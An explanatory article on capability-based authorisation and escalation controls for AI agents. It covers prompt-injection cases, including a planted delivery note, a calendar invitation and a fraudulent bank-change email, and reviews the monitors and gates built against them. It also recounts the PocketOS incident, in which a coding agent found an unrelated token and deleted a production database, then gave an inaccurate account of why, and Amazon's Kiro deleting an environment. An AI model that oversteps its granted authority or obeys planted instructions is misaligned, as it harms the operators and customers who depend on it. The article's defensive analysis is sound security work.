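# Capability-based authorisation and escalation controls for AI agent actions

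## What it means to authorise an agent's action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, some of which takes the form of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, with named arguments, for outside software to do something, such as look up an order, send an email or delete a file. Authorisation is the decision whether a particular call may run. Under capability-based authorisation, a call runs only if the agent holds a capability, which is a specific grant for that operation on that resource. When an organisation does not want software alone to decide on a call, escalation controls refer it to a person or some other higher authority and hold it until they respond.

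Most of the vocabulary comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one machine and each needed protection from the others' programs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, state that none of the underlying security principles is new. The new element is the kind of program making the requests. A payroll program in 1975 made the requests its programmer had written, whereas an agent generates its requests as it runs, based on a goal in plain language and whatever it has read along the way, which may include text from strangers.

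### One refund, from request to effect

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer logs in to an online shop and tells its support agent that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken and that they want the £40 back. The software around the agent's model puts this message into the model's context, along with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model emits a tool call to look up the order, receives the result, and then emits a second call with operation "refund", order 1182 and amount 40.

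So far no money has moved. The call is a proposal held in the memory of the program that runs the agent. That program, or a gateway behind it, either forwards the call to the payment service with a credential the service accepts, or stops it. If the call goes through, the payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the model notifies the customer.

Authentication, authorisation and attribution are easily confused. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking the customer's password or the key presented by the agent's program. Authorisation determines whether that party may have a particular action carried out. Attribution identifies who is accountable for the action afterwards. The shop can know that a request came from its support agent and still have no rule on whether that agent may refund this order. It can also have a good rule but find,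 a month later, that its ledger shows forty refunds from one shared service account, with no record of which agent made them or for whom.

Surapani and colleagues call that last condition the attribution gap. They cite an industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, though they qualify the figure with "if representative". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states the corresponding aim of establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation".

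### The check and where it sits

Security engineers split the authorisation check into two components. The policy decision point takes the facts of the call and returns a verdict. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call and forwards or blocks it based on that verdict. In the shop, the gateway in front of the payment service could be the enforcement point, and a rules engine beside it could be the decision point.

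Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt, a system message or alignment training cannot serve as an enforcement point, because a model's compliance is probabilistic, cannot be verified for every possible input, and leaves no record of a decision. They do not dismiss training, since a model that proposes fewer bad calls leaves fewer for a check outside the model to block.

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They add that a system that stores the result of an earlier check must update it when the authority changes. An agent that gets approval at the start of a session and then relies on it for an hour falls short of complete mediation.

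Their principle of least privilege is that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the support agent, that might mean permission to refund only the order under discussion, up to the price the customer paid. A key that can refund every order in the shop grants far more than the job needs. Excess privileges can lead to serious harm even without an attacker, as in the deletion at the company PocketOS.

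Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for starting from no access and listing the conditions for permission, rather than starting from access and listing exceptions. They reasoned that a mistake in a permission rule usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a prohibition allows access and may go unnoticed for years. The same reasoning supports failing closed, which means denying the action when a check is missing, fails or gets no answer.

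Where to put the enforcement point is less settled. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted line telling the assistant to send salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an external recipient, so it must either refuse all external mail or let this message out. A guard in the software that runs the main agent can detect that the instruction came from an invitation, provided it tracks the source of each piece of content, but a sub-agent that reaches the email tool by another route bypasses it. A check closer to the model has more information about the task but controls less, so Surapani and colleagues conclude that a deployment needs checks at several places. The trade-off is convincing, although they support it with a worked example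 rather than a test.

### Whose authority is it?

The parties in such a chain are principals. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". A shared service account breaks this link between permission and responsibility.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an agent in five layers:

| Layer | Principal | In the refund |
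|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user, or the person whose data is involved | The customer |
| 1 | Operator that deploys the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials | The shop |
| 2 | Orchestrator, the main model that plans the task | The support agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents that the orchestrator starts | Perhaps a helper that checks photos of the damage |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, where effects happen | The order database and the payment service |

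Authority should only narrow as it passes down this hierarchy, a property known as attenuation. The photo helper needs to see one picture, so it should not inherit the power to pay. An action's delegation chain is the sequence of principals through which authority passed before the action.

The refund fits the scheme imperfectly. The review treats layer 0 as the source of legitimate authority, which suits a personal assistant working in its owner's mailbox. But a customer cannot delegate the right to spend the shop's money, because the customer never had that right. The agent acts on the customer's claim on order 1182 and uses the shop's power to pay, so it carries authority from both parties. In the 1970s, a compiler on a commercial timesharing computer also carried authority from two parties, and it destroyed the company's billing records.

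### Access lists, capabilities and Hardy's compiler

The two classic ways to record who may do what are access control lists and capabilities. An access control list is attached to an object, such as a file, and names the principals who may use it. A guard checks each requester's name against the list. A capability is held by the user, and Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may access the object it names.

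*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966 and to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who were designing the supervisor program for a machine that ran many computations at once. In their design, every computation had its own list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program referred to a segment by its position in the list, so it could not refer to a segment that had no entry. Researchers have since revived the idea for AI agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026), for example, proposes capability-based authorisation while the agent runs.

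Lists and tickets mostly lead to the same decisions when a program works only for itself, but they differ when it acts for somebody else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler in the system directory SYSX let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing file was in the same directory, and a user who had learned its name supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

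Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. If the compiler refuses file names in other directories, it breaks a useful feature. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a user with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. That solved the compiler's problem, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned files.

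The licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program attempts, without the program presenting a specific grant. Under capabilities, the user would give the compiler a ticket to the output file instead of its name, and the compiler would hold a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user with no access to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give the compiler. Hardy was not neutral, since his employer built a capability-based operating system, KeyKOS, but anyone can check his argument step by step.

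### Why an agent is a confused deputy

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, now the standard term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term formally with four conditions, all of which the compiler meets: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result.

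Read literally, the definition also covers every proper refund. The customer cannot move the shop's money, but the agent can, and it does so because the customer asked. Services exist to exercise authority that the requester lacks. The definition omits whether the owner of the authority wanted it used this way. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that condition: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

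Language models make this confusion easy to produce. The shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and a courier's note on the order all reach the model as text in one context, and only the model's judgement separates instructions from data. Suppose the agent holds a key that can refund any order, and somebody has written in a delivery note that support staff should refund order 9057 in full. The agent opens the note for an ordinary reason, the model treats the sentence as an instruction, and the payment service receives a refund call with a valid key. This is indirect prompt injection, and it has the same structure as the Tymshare accident, because the agent applies the shop's key to an order number supplied by a stranger, just as the compiler applied its own licence to a file name supplied by a user.

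Surapani and colleagues conclude that an injection's severity depends on how much authority is available at that moment, rather than on how clever the text is. A filter that catches most malicious text still leaves that authority available to the text it misses.

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that sits outside the model and checks every action that would move data. They put two open models in the role of a delegated worker and planted instructions in 45 task traces. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. These are small models from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the agents that companies run now. The monitor stopped all of these proposals, but any correct monitor would have done the same, because each attack went beyond what the worker's grant allowed. The check belongs outside the model because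 its refusals then don't depend on how thoroughly the planted text has misled the model.

### The four rules

The argument so far leads to four rules for an agent's actions:

1. Every action needs an explicitly granted capability.
2. Every action has an identity to which it belongs, with a record of how authority reached that identity.
3. Privileged permissions come only from explicit policy.
4. An action whose escalation is unresolved does not run.

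The third rule is needed in addition to the first because an agent can receive a capability in several ways, including from another agent or through a default configuration. A valid grant is enough for a routine operation, but if the organisation has marked an operation as privileged, such as a refund above £200 or a change to somebody's permissions, a person with the authority to do so must also have written a rule that allows it. *Right to History* (2026) implements a strict version in which the system rejects any action without a matching declaration, and only the root actor may write to the system's own files and its ledger. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent cannot enlarge its declared authority merely by discovering or learning a new technical ability. Its evaluation did not separately test agents that learn continually,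 so for them the principle remains a design constraint.

In the fourth rule, "escalation" means referring an action to a person or higher authority for a decision. It is a safeguard, used for example when a support agent sends a £300 refund to a supervisor. Privilege escalation is a breach in which an agent obtains or uses more authority than anyone granted, for example by finding an administrator's key in a configuration file and using it.

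For software to check the rules, they have to refer only to recorded facts. Let a trace be the sequence of events in a run of the system: grants and revocations, changes of policy, escalations and the answers to them, and executed actions. Write an action as *a* = (*s*, *o*, *r*, *x*), where *s* is the acting identity, *o* the operation, *r* the resource and *x* the arguments. Write *H* for the history up to the moment before *a* runs. Then for every executed action *a*:

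1. There is a capability *c*, live at the end of *H*, such that holder(*c*) = *s*, *o* ∈ operations(*c*), *r* ∈ resources(*c*), and *x* satisfies constraints(*c*). "Live" means that someone with authority issued it, nobody has revoked it and its time has not run out.
2. There is exactly one acting identity *s*, and *H* contains a delegation chain *p*₀ → *p*₁ → … → *p*ₖ = *s* that starts from a person or organisation.
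3. If *o* on *r* is privileged, the policy in force at the end of *H* contains a rule that explicitly permits *a*.
4. *H* contains no escalation of *a* that is still pending or that ended in refusal.

Each condition is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. The £40 refund passes if the support agent holds a live capability for refunds on order 1182 up to £40, the log shows that the shop delegated it, and nobody has escalated the call. The refund on order 9057 fails the first condition regardless of how the model interpreted the delivery note.

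Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that their monitor has a property close to the first two conditions. Every executed data transfer is backed by a chain of capabilities that begins with a user's grant. Each capability in the chain is active and no wider than its parent, and the last one covers the actor, purpose, operation, data labels and destination. The proof is by induction on the trace. The monitor creates a child grant only after checking that it is narrower, and releases an action only after checking the grant, so a chain that was sound before an event is still sound after it.

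The words "for every executed action" matter because an agent can reach its goal and still take an unauthorised step. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that calling an agent competent means claiming that some run reaches the goal, while calling it reliable means making a claim about every step of the run it took. For example, issuing a correct refund does not excuse an unauthorised look at another customer's file along the way.

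Stating the rules over histories also shows that a monitor can enforce them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. According to Basin's (2012) summary, these policies must be safety properties, meaning that the sequence of actions so far is enough to tell whether the run complies, and that nothing bad happens at any point. All four conditions have this form, provided every action passes through the monitor.

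Safety properties do not guarantee that anything good ever happens. A system that runs nothing satisfies all four rules, and an escalation that nobody answers satisfies the fourth indefinitely while the customer waits. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore paired each of their 45 attacks with a legitimate version of the same task, so that a monitor could not score well by blocking everything.

### What a permitted action can still do

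If the customer lied about the kettle being broken, the refund still meets all four conditions and the shop loses £40. The rules determine whether an action is authorised, but an authorised action can still be unwise, dishonest or something nobody wanted.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) try to cover more of this in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They argue that the same command to delete a file can be routine cleaning or an attack, depending on who gave the instruction and what the task was, so a secure action must also serve the objective the user authorised. Testing this requires determining which input the model followed and how well the action fits the goal. They define these as "oracle functions" and acknowledge that perfect implementations may not exist. The four rules rely on records instead of such oracles, so they cannot distinguish a useful refund from a pointless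 one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a sharper limit for monitors that check who is acting, for what purpose, with which labelled data and towards which destination, but not the content or volume of the message. If such a monitor permits an agent to make a harmless post where outsiders can read it, it will also permit a post containing a secret, because everything it checks is identical. In their multi-turn test, attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 workflows on an unguarded system and in 9 on the guarded one, all of them through public code-review comments that the agent was authorised to post.

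Since the first rule covers arguments, a capability could in principle also restrict a message's content, but someone would have to define which content is secret. In a separate test, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret data stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

A monitor also enforces a grant even when the grant is a bad one. With narrow grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When the experimenters added one external destination to the grant for convenience and left the monitor unchanged, 30 succeeded. Using a monitor therefore shifts much of the trust people might have placed in the model to whoever writes the grants.

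Finally, the effects of permitted actions add up. A capability for refunds of up to £40 allows a hundred refunds of £40 unless the grant also limits how many times it can be used. Money is easy to limit because a counter can track the total. Surapani and colleagues are more concerned about information, because an assistant with authorised access to a calendar, a location history and a mailbox may infer something that none of the three would disclose alone. They compared ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements, and limiting this kind of accumulation was the only requirement that no family fully met.

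## Two outages caused by excess authority: PocketOS and AWS Kiro

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, a coding agent called Kiro had deleted a working environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. No account of either incident mentions an attacker or planted text. The agents used valid permissions that went well beyond what their tasks required.

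### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written the day after the deletion. His customers were still missing their data at the time, and much of the post is a complaint against two suppliers.

On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further, and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk on which a service keeps its data. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To authorise the deletion, the agent searched for an API token, a string that a program sends with a request to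 prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. The volume belonged to production, the system that customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups stored with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

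In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the central part of this account, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to call volumeDelete on a production volume. The credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure come only from Crane. Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, retold his post, so they do not corroborate it.

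The evidence for the agent's motive is weaker still. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". Crane calls this reply a confession, but a model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the text available to it, and that explanation may not match what produced the action. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive "git commands", but it had sent a request to Railway's API, not a command to the version-control program git. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the production volume's identifier.

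Railway restored the data on the Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took place within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was therefore wrong that the data had gone, although he had correctly described what he could reach that weekend. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

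### Why a token for domains could delete a volume

Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token customers can create. An account token can perform any API action its owner may perform, on everything the owner can access. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment within one project. All three limit where a token works, but the documentation lists no type that limits which operations a token can perform. PocketOS's token was an account token that Crane meant for domains, but nothing in the token recorded that purpose.

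Crane claims that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that each is "effectively root" (root is an administrator account with unlimited access). He seems to be right about operations but is wrong about environments, because a project token for staging could not have touched production. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. This only partly answers Crane, because if the domains belonged to production services, PocketOS would have needed a production token, and Railway describes nothing that would stop such a token from deleting the production volume too.

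Railway's API was also known to delete volumes without a grace period. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* already warned that the operation was permanent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

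Railway closed that gap within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too, and he promised to revisit how customers choose tokens. By August, Railway was advising agents to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job", though it still offered the same three types.

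Posts on the support forum give mixed evidence about the repair. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) asked for help in June after deleting a live project from the command line, and was told that command-line and API deletions were still immediate and permanent. That case concerned a whole project, so the changelog may still have been accurate about single volumes. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, later complained that volumes remained after a successful volumeDelete call. Railway's automated reply said that the volumes were being kept for the 48 hours and that Railway had emailed a link for restoring them.

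The delay makes a mistaken deletion much less damaging, but it doesn't reduce the agent's authority. An account token can still delete a production volume, and the owner has to notice in time.

### The four rules at PocketOS

The rule that every action needs an explicitly granted capability would have required the agent to have its own live grant to delete this volume. The token it used allowed the deletion because it covered everything in the account, but nobody had issued that token to the agent. Railway did not enforce the rule and checked only that the token was valid and what its owner could do. Enforcing the rule would have stopped the call, either by limiting the token to domain operations, which do not include volumeDelete, or by tying it to one program and rejecting it when a different program presented it.

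Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asked in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* why anyone gave an agent production credentials. According to Crane, nobody did so on purpose. The token was in a file the agent could read, and a token of this kind works for whoever presents it, so the agent escalated its privileges with no attacker involved.

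The rule on identity was also missing. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the request as it would one from a person's command line or an automated deployment job. If the agent had had a separate identity, Railway's records would have shown which program made the call, and Crane would have depended less on the model's own account. By itself, a separate identity would have explained the deletion afterwards but not prevented it.

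The deletion also did not need permission from any explicit policy on privileged operations. The only prohibitions were instructions to the model, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". If Railway's API had refused to delete production volumes unless a named person had allowed it, it would have stopped the call, even with the overbroad token. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation for a feature that can block commands likely to damage production. His post does not establish whether that feature was running, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

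The deletion did not technically break the remaining rule, that an action with an unresolved escalation does not run, because nobody had escalated it. The rule has an effect only if something else, usually a policy on privileged operations, requires the system to escalate. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, does not meet this requirement, because an agent that can send the request can also send the name. His other suggestions, a text message or an email to a person, would work as long as the agent cannot read that person's messages.

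### Kiro: the Financial Times and Amazon

Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 and pressed its own engineers to use it, aiming for 80 percent to do so weekly. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in December. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly affecting China.

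The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, according to The Decoder. Changes of this kind normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". According to Futurism, the earlier one involved a different Amazon coding assistant.

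In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer asked about the interruption. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the engineer's role, or set of permissions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, that users configure what it may do, and that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

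The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because both are consistent with a 13-hour interruption to one reporting tool in one region. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration, and its statement does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

The two statements differ more on the second event. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports Amazon's first response, that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The later statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both could be true if the failure was in an internal system, but the first response seems to accept that something happened.

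The two accounts agree about authority, since each describes an engineer with more access than the job required and an agent acting with that access. Amazon's comparison with other tools is sound as far as permissions go, because a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. The role's settings don't show whether a person would have chosen to.

### The four rules at AWS

A specific capability for Kiro would have been the surest protection. According to the Financial Times, the agent had no grant of its own and acted with the engineer's permissions, which is ambient authority. A grant limited to the intended changes would have blocked the deletion, whoever was at fault for the role. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a related problem in the institute's own testing, where agents deliberately given open internet access took unsanctioned actions directed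 at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 evaluation runs.

It is harder to say whether a rule on privileged permissions was missing. AWS had a practice of requiring a second approval, but it did not bind these engineers. The role was itself a written set of permissions. If it included deleting the environment, a program checking the action against the role would have found an explicit permission that nobody intended. The rule would have stopped Kiro only if deleting a production environment had required permission separate from the role, from someone entitled to give it.

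AWS did not require a second approval, so nothing held the deletion back. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this is a poor substitute because the request goes to the engineer using the tool, so the same person can start the work and approve it. Neither account establishes whether the engineer approved such a request or had configured Kiro not to ask. If AWS had required a colleague's approval before execution, the deletion would have waited, and the outcome would have depended on whether the colleague saw the danger. Mandatory peer review restores that step, although The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers an agent's access.

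Giving Kiro a separate identity would not have prevented the outage while it kept the engineer's permissions, but it would have helped with the dispute that followed. A log that distinguished the agent's proposal from the engineer's approval could show whether a person agreed to the deletion or the agent acted unattended. Amazon has published no such log. AI's role came into question again in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC found that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

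## LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe: offering a tool is not authorising a call

The agents at PocketOS and AWS used credentials that covered far more than their tasks. Developers often try to prevent this by offering the model only a few tools. A refund agent with no tool for deleting databases is much less likely to delete one. But limiting the tools does not determine whether the agent may send a particular amount to a particular account.

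In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of how three toolkits authorise tool calls. LangChain and LlamaIndex are open-source frameworks that offer tools to a model and run the calls it makes. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, from the payments company Stripe, gives agents tools for handling money. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of each at fixed versions, looking for a check that examines every call, including its argument values, and denies it unless a policy allows it. All three toolkits let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but none ran such a check by default.

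The audit uses the term "capability gating" for choosing tools. "Tool exposure" would be less confusing, because a tool list specifies only operations, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense also specifies a resource.

### Why a type check accepts the attacker's account

When a framework exposes a tool, it gives the model the tool's name, a description and a schema listing the arguments and their types. A payout tool might take a destination as text and an amount as a number. When the model emits a call, the framework looks up the name, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the tool's code.

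Suppose an email in a supplier's thread states that the supplier has changed banks and that the next payment should go to acct_ATTACKER_999. The model then emits a payout call with that destination. The call passes validation because the schema requires only that the destination be text. A stricter format check would pass it too, because an attacker who wants the money will supply a real account number with the correct length, prefix and check digits. Even a query to the bank would confirm that the account exists. The payout is unauthorised because the business never agreed to pay this account, which can't be determined from the account number.

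A developer can list the permitted accounts in the schema as the only valid values. The type check then authorises the destination, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date. But the developer has to think of adding the list, and the call runs just as well without it.

### ScopeGate, step by step

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, sits between the model's call and the tool. It serves as both decision point and enforcement point, and compares each call with a policy that the operator keeps outside the model's reach. (Some other systems let a model draft the policy from the user's request.) Its steps run in a fixed order:

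1. **Scope.** The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. **Authorisation.** The argument values must be ones the policy allows. For a payout, the destination must belong to a set of verified accounts.
3. **Money.** The amount must be a finite number within the policy's ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** The call must carry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
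5. **Default.** ScopeGate denies anything that the policy does not explicitly allow.

Take a call to the tool "create_payout" with destination acct_MERCHANT_001, amount 250 and key "invoice-4471". The policy lists this tool, has acct_MERCHANT_001 as its only verified account and sets a ceiling of 500. (The account names come from Mellafe Zuvic's tests, and the other values are illustrative.) The tool is on the list, the account is in the verified set, 250 is finite and below 500, and the key is there. The policy therefore allows the call, the default denial does not apply, and ScopeGate forwards the call to the payment service. Changing one item at a time gives these results:

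| Change to the call | Result |
|---|---|
| None | ScopeGate forwards it |
| Tool name is "create_payout_v2" | Denied at scope |
| Destination is acct_ATTACKER_999 | Denied at authorisation |
| Amount is 5,000 | Denied at money |
| Key is missing | Denied at idempotency |

These steps check each call separately. The idempotency key stops an accidental retry from paying twice, but an agent could generate a new key for each payout, so the policy would still need a limit on the total. ScopeGate also cannot verify that the business owes the merchant 250.

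ScopeGate checks each call against a policy rather than requiring the agent to present a grant, so it is closer to an access list than to Hardy's tickets. *AGENTCAP*, which cites the audit, uses signed tokens.

### An amount that is not a number

An early prototype had a bug in how it handled amounts. The format computers use for most non-whole numbers includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to any value is false.

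A programmer might write a ceiling as "if the amount is greater than 500, deny". If the amount is NaN ("not a number"), the comparison is false, so the program skips the denial. The check raises no error and fails open, letting through an amount that nobody approved. A type check doesn't catch this, because programming languages treat NaN as a number. Models usually write their arguments in JSON, and Python's standard JSON parser accepts the bare word NaN, so the value can also come from a model's output.

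Reversing the condition to "allow only if the amount is at most 500" would have denied NaN, because that comparison is false too. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing the conditions for permission. The reversed condition would still allow an amount of −250, so a careful check also sets a lower bound. ScopeGate now denies a NaN amount at the money step, and the demonstration script published with its code tests for this.

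### The evaluation

In the central test, Mellafe Zuvic passed an unauthorised payout to LangChain's default dispatch, the code that runs whichever tool the model has requested, with a mock payment service behind it. The payout ran, but with ScopeGate in place the identical call was stopped at the authorisation step. A companion demonstration showed the payout running in LlamaIndex as well. The comparison doesn't depend on any model's behaviour, so it is good evidence about the frameworks' defaults. It is weaker evidence for ScopeGate in particular, since any gate with the right list of accounts would have denied the call.

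Two further tests measured whether unauthorised calls could bypass ScopeGate. The first used a fixed set of 48 unauthorised calls, including ones with wrong types, variant tool names, odd amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In the second, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an adaptive attacker for 40 iterations. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, which ScopeGate denied, two harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed, and nine malformed outputs.

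Mellafe Zuvic also tested whether models would attempt such a payout. Two inexpensive models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, ran in a replica of a WhatsApp payment assistant and received a plausible finance update like those fraudsters send to companies. Both attempted the payout in ten out of ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the controls, five from each model. Since gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, the attempt rates may not hold for current models.

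If the 29 attempts had been independent samples of what attackers try, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. They were not independent samples, and ScopeGate is deterministic, so the same call always gets the same answer under the same policy. The remaining uncertainty is about calls that nobody has tried. The same person wrote the control and designed its tests, the payments were mock ones, and the budget for the adaptive attack was small. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the results do not prove a bypass impossible, and that the gate limits what a misled model can do but does not stop it from being misled.

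The ten benign controls are the weakest part of the evidence. A real business regularly pays accounts it has never paid before, and ScopeGate will deny those payouts until someone adds the accounts to the verified set. That is the right behaviour, but it gives a fraudster a reason to send the same email to the person who maintains the set. Mellafe Zuvic leaves attacks that corrupt the policy through other agents for future work.

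### Whether the defaults have changed

As of November 2026, developers using LangChain still had to add per-call checks themselves. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes optional middleware (code that runs around an agent's tool calls) that pauses calls to listed tools until a person responds. Unlisted tools run without review, which is the reverse of ScopeGate's default. From version 1.3.3, developers can also attach a test called "when", which uses the argument values to decide whether a call needs to pause.

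This makes a per-call check possible, but LangChain runs the test again when the agent resumes. If the test no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a test might pause any payout that exceeds what is left of the day's budget. If a payout pauses at 11.50 at night and the reviewer rejects it at nine the next morning, it still runs, because the budget reset at midnight. The documentation warns that the test must give the same result for the same call, but a limit based on a running total, which is an obvious thing to want, breaks that condition.

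LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* leaves even more to the developer. In its example, the developer writes the request for confirmation into the dangerous tool's own code, so a tool without such a request runs without confirmation. The documentation also suggests that another agent could give the confirmation.

Stripe has changed more, though on its servers and not in the toolkit. In October, Pangan reported in *A complete overview of the Stripe Agent Toolkit in 2026* that both toolkit packages were last released in February. According to Stripe's *Migration Guide*, version 0.7.0 of the toolkit removed the setting where developers listed permitted actions. Permissions now depend entirely on a restricted key, a credential whose permissions the account holder selects and Stripe enforces on its server. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine that server's internals, so the finding about Stripe covers only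 the toolkit's public code.

In April, before the audit, Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) previewed identities, scope rules and approval flows for agents. *API keys* now describes restricted keys that an account holder can tag as belonging to an agent. *Set up two-party approvals* explains that when an agent uses a tagged key to request a refund, a payout or one of several other sensitive actions, Stripe holds the request until a designated reviewer approves it. The request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. Administrators can make approval depend on the amount or delete the default rules. Under the default rules, a payout like the one in the audit would wait for a person's approval.

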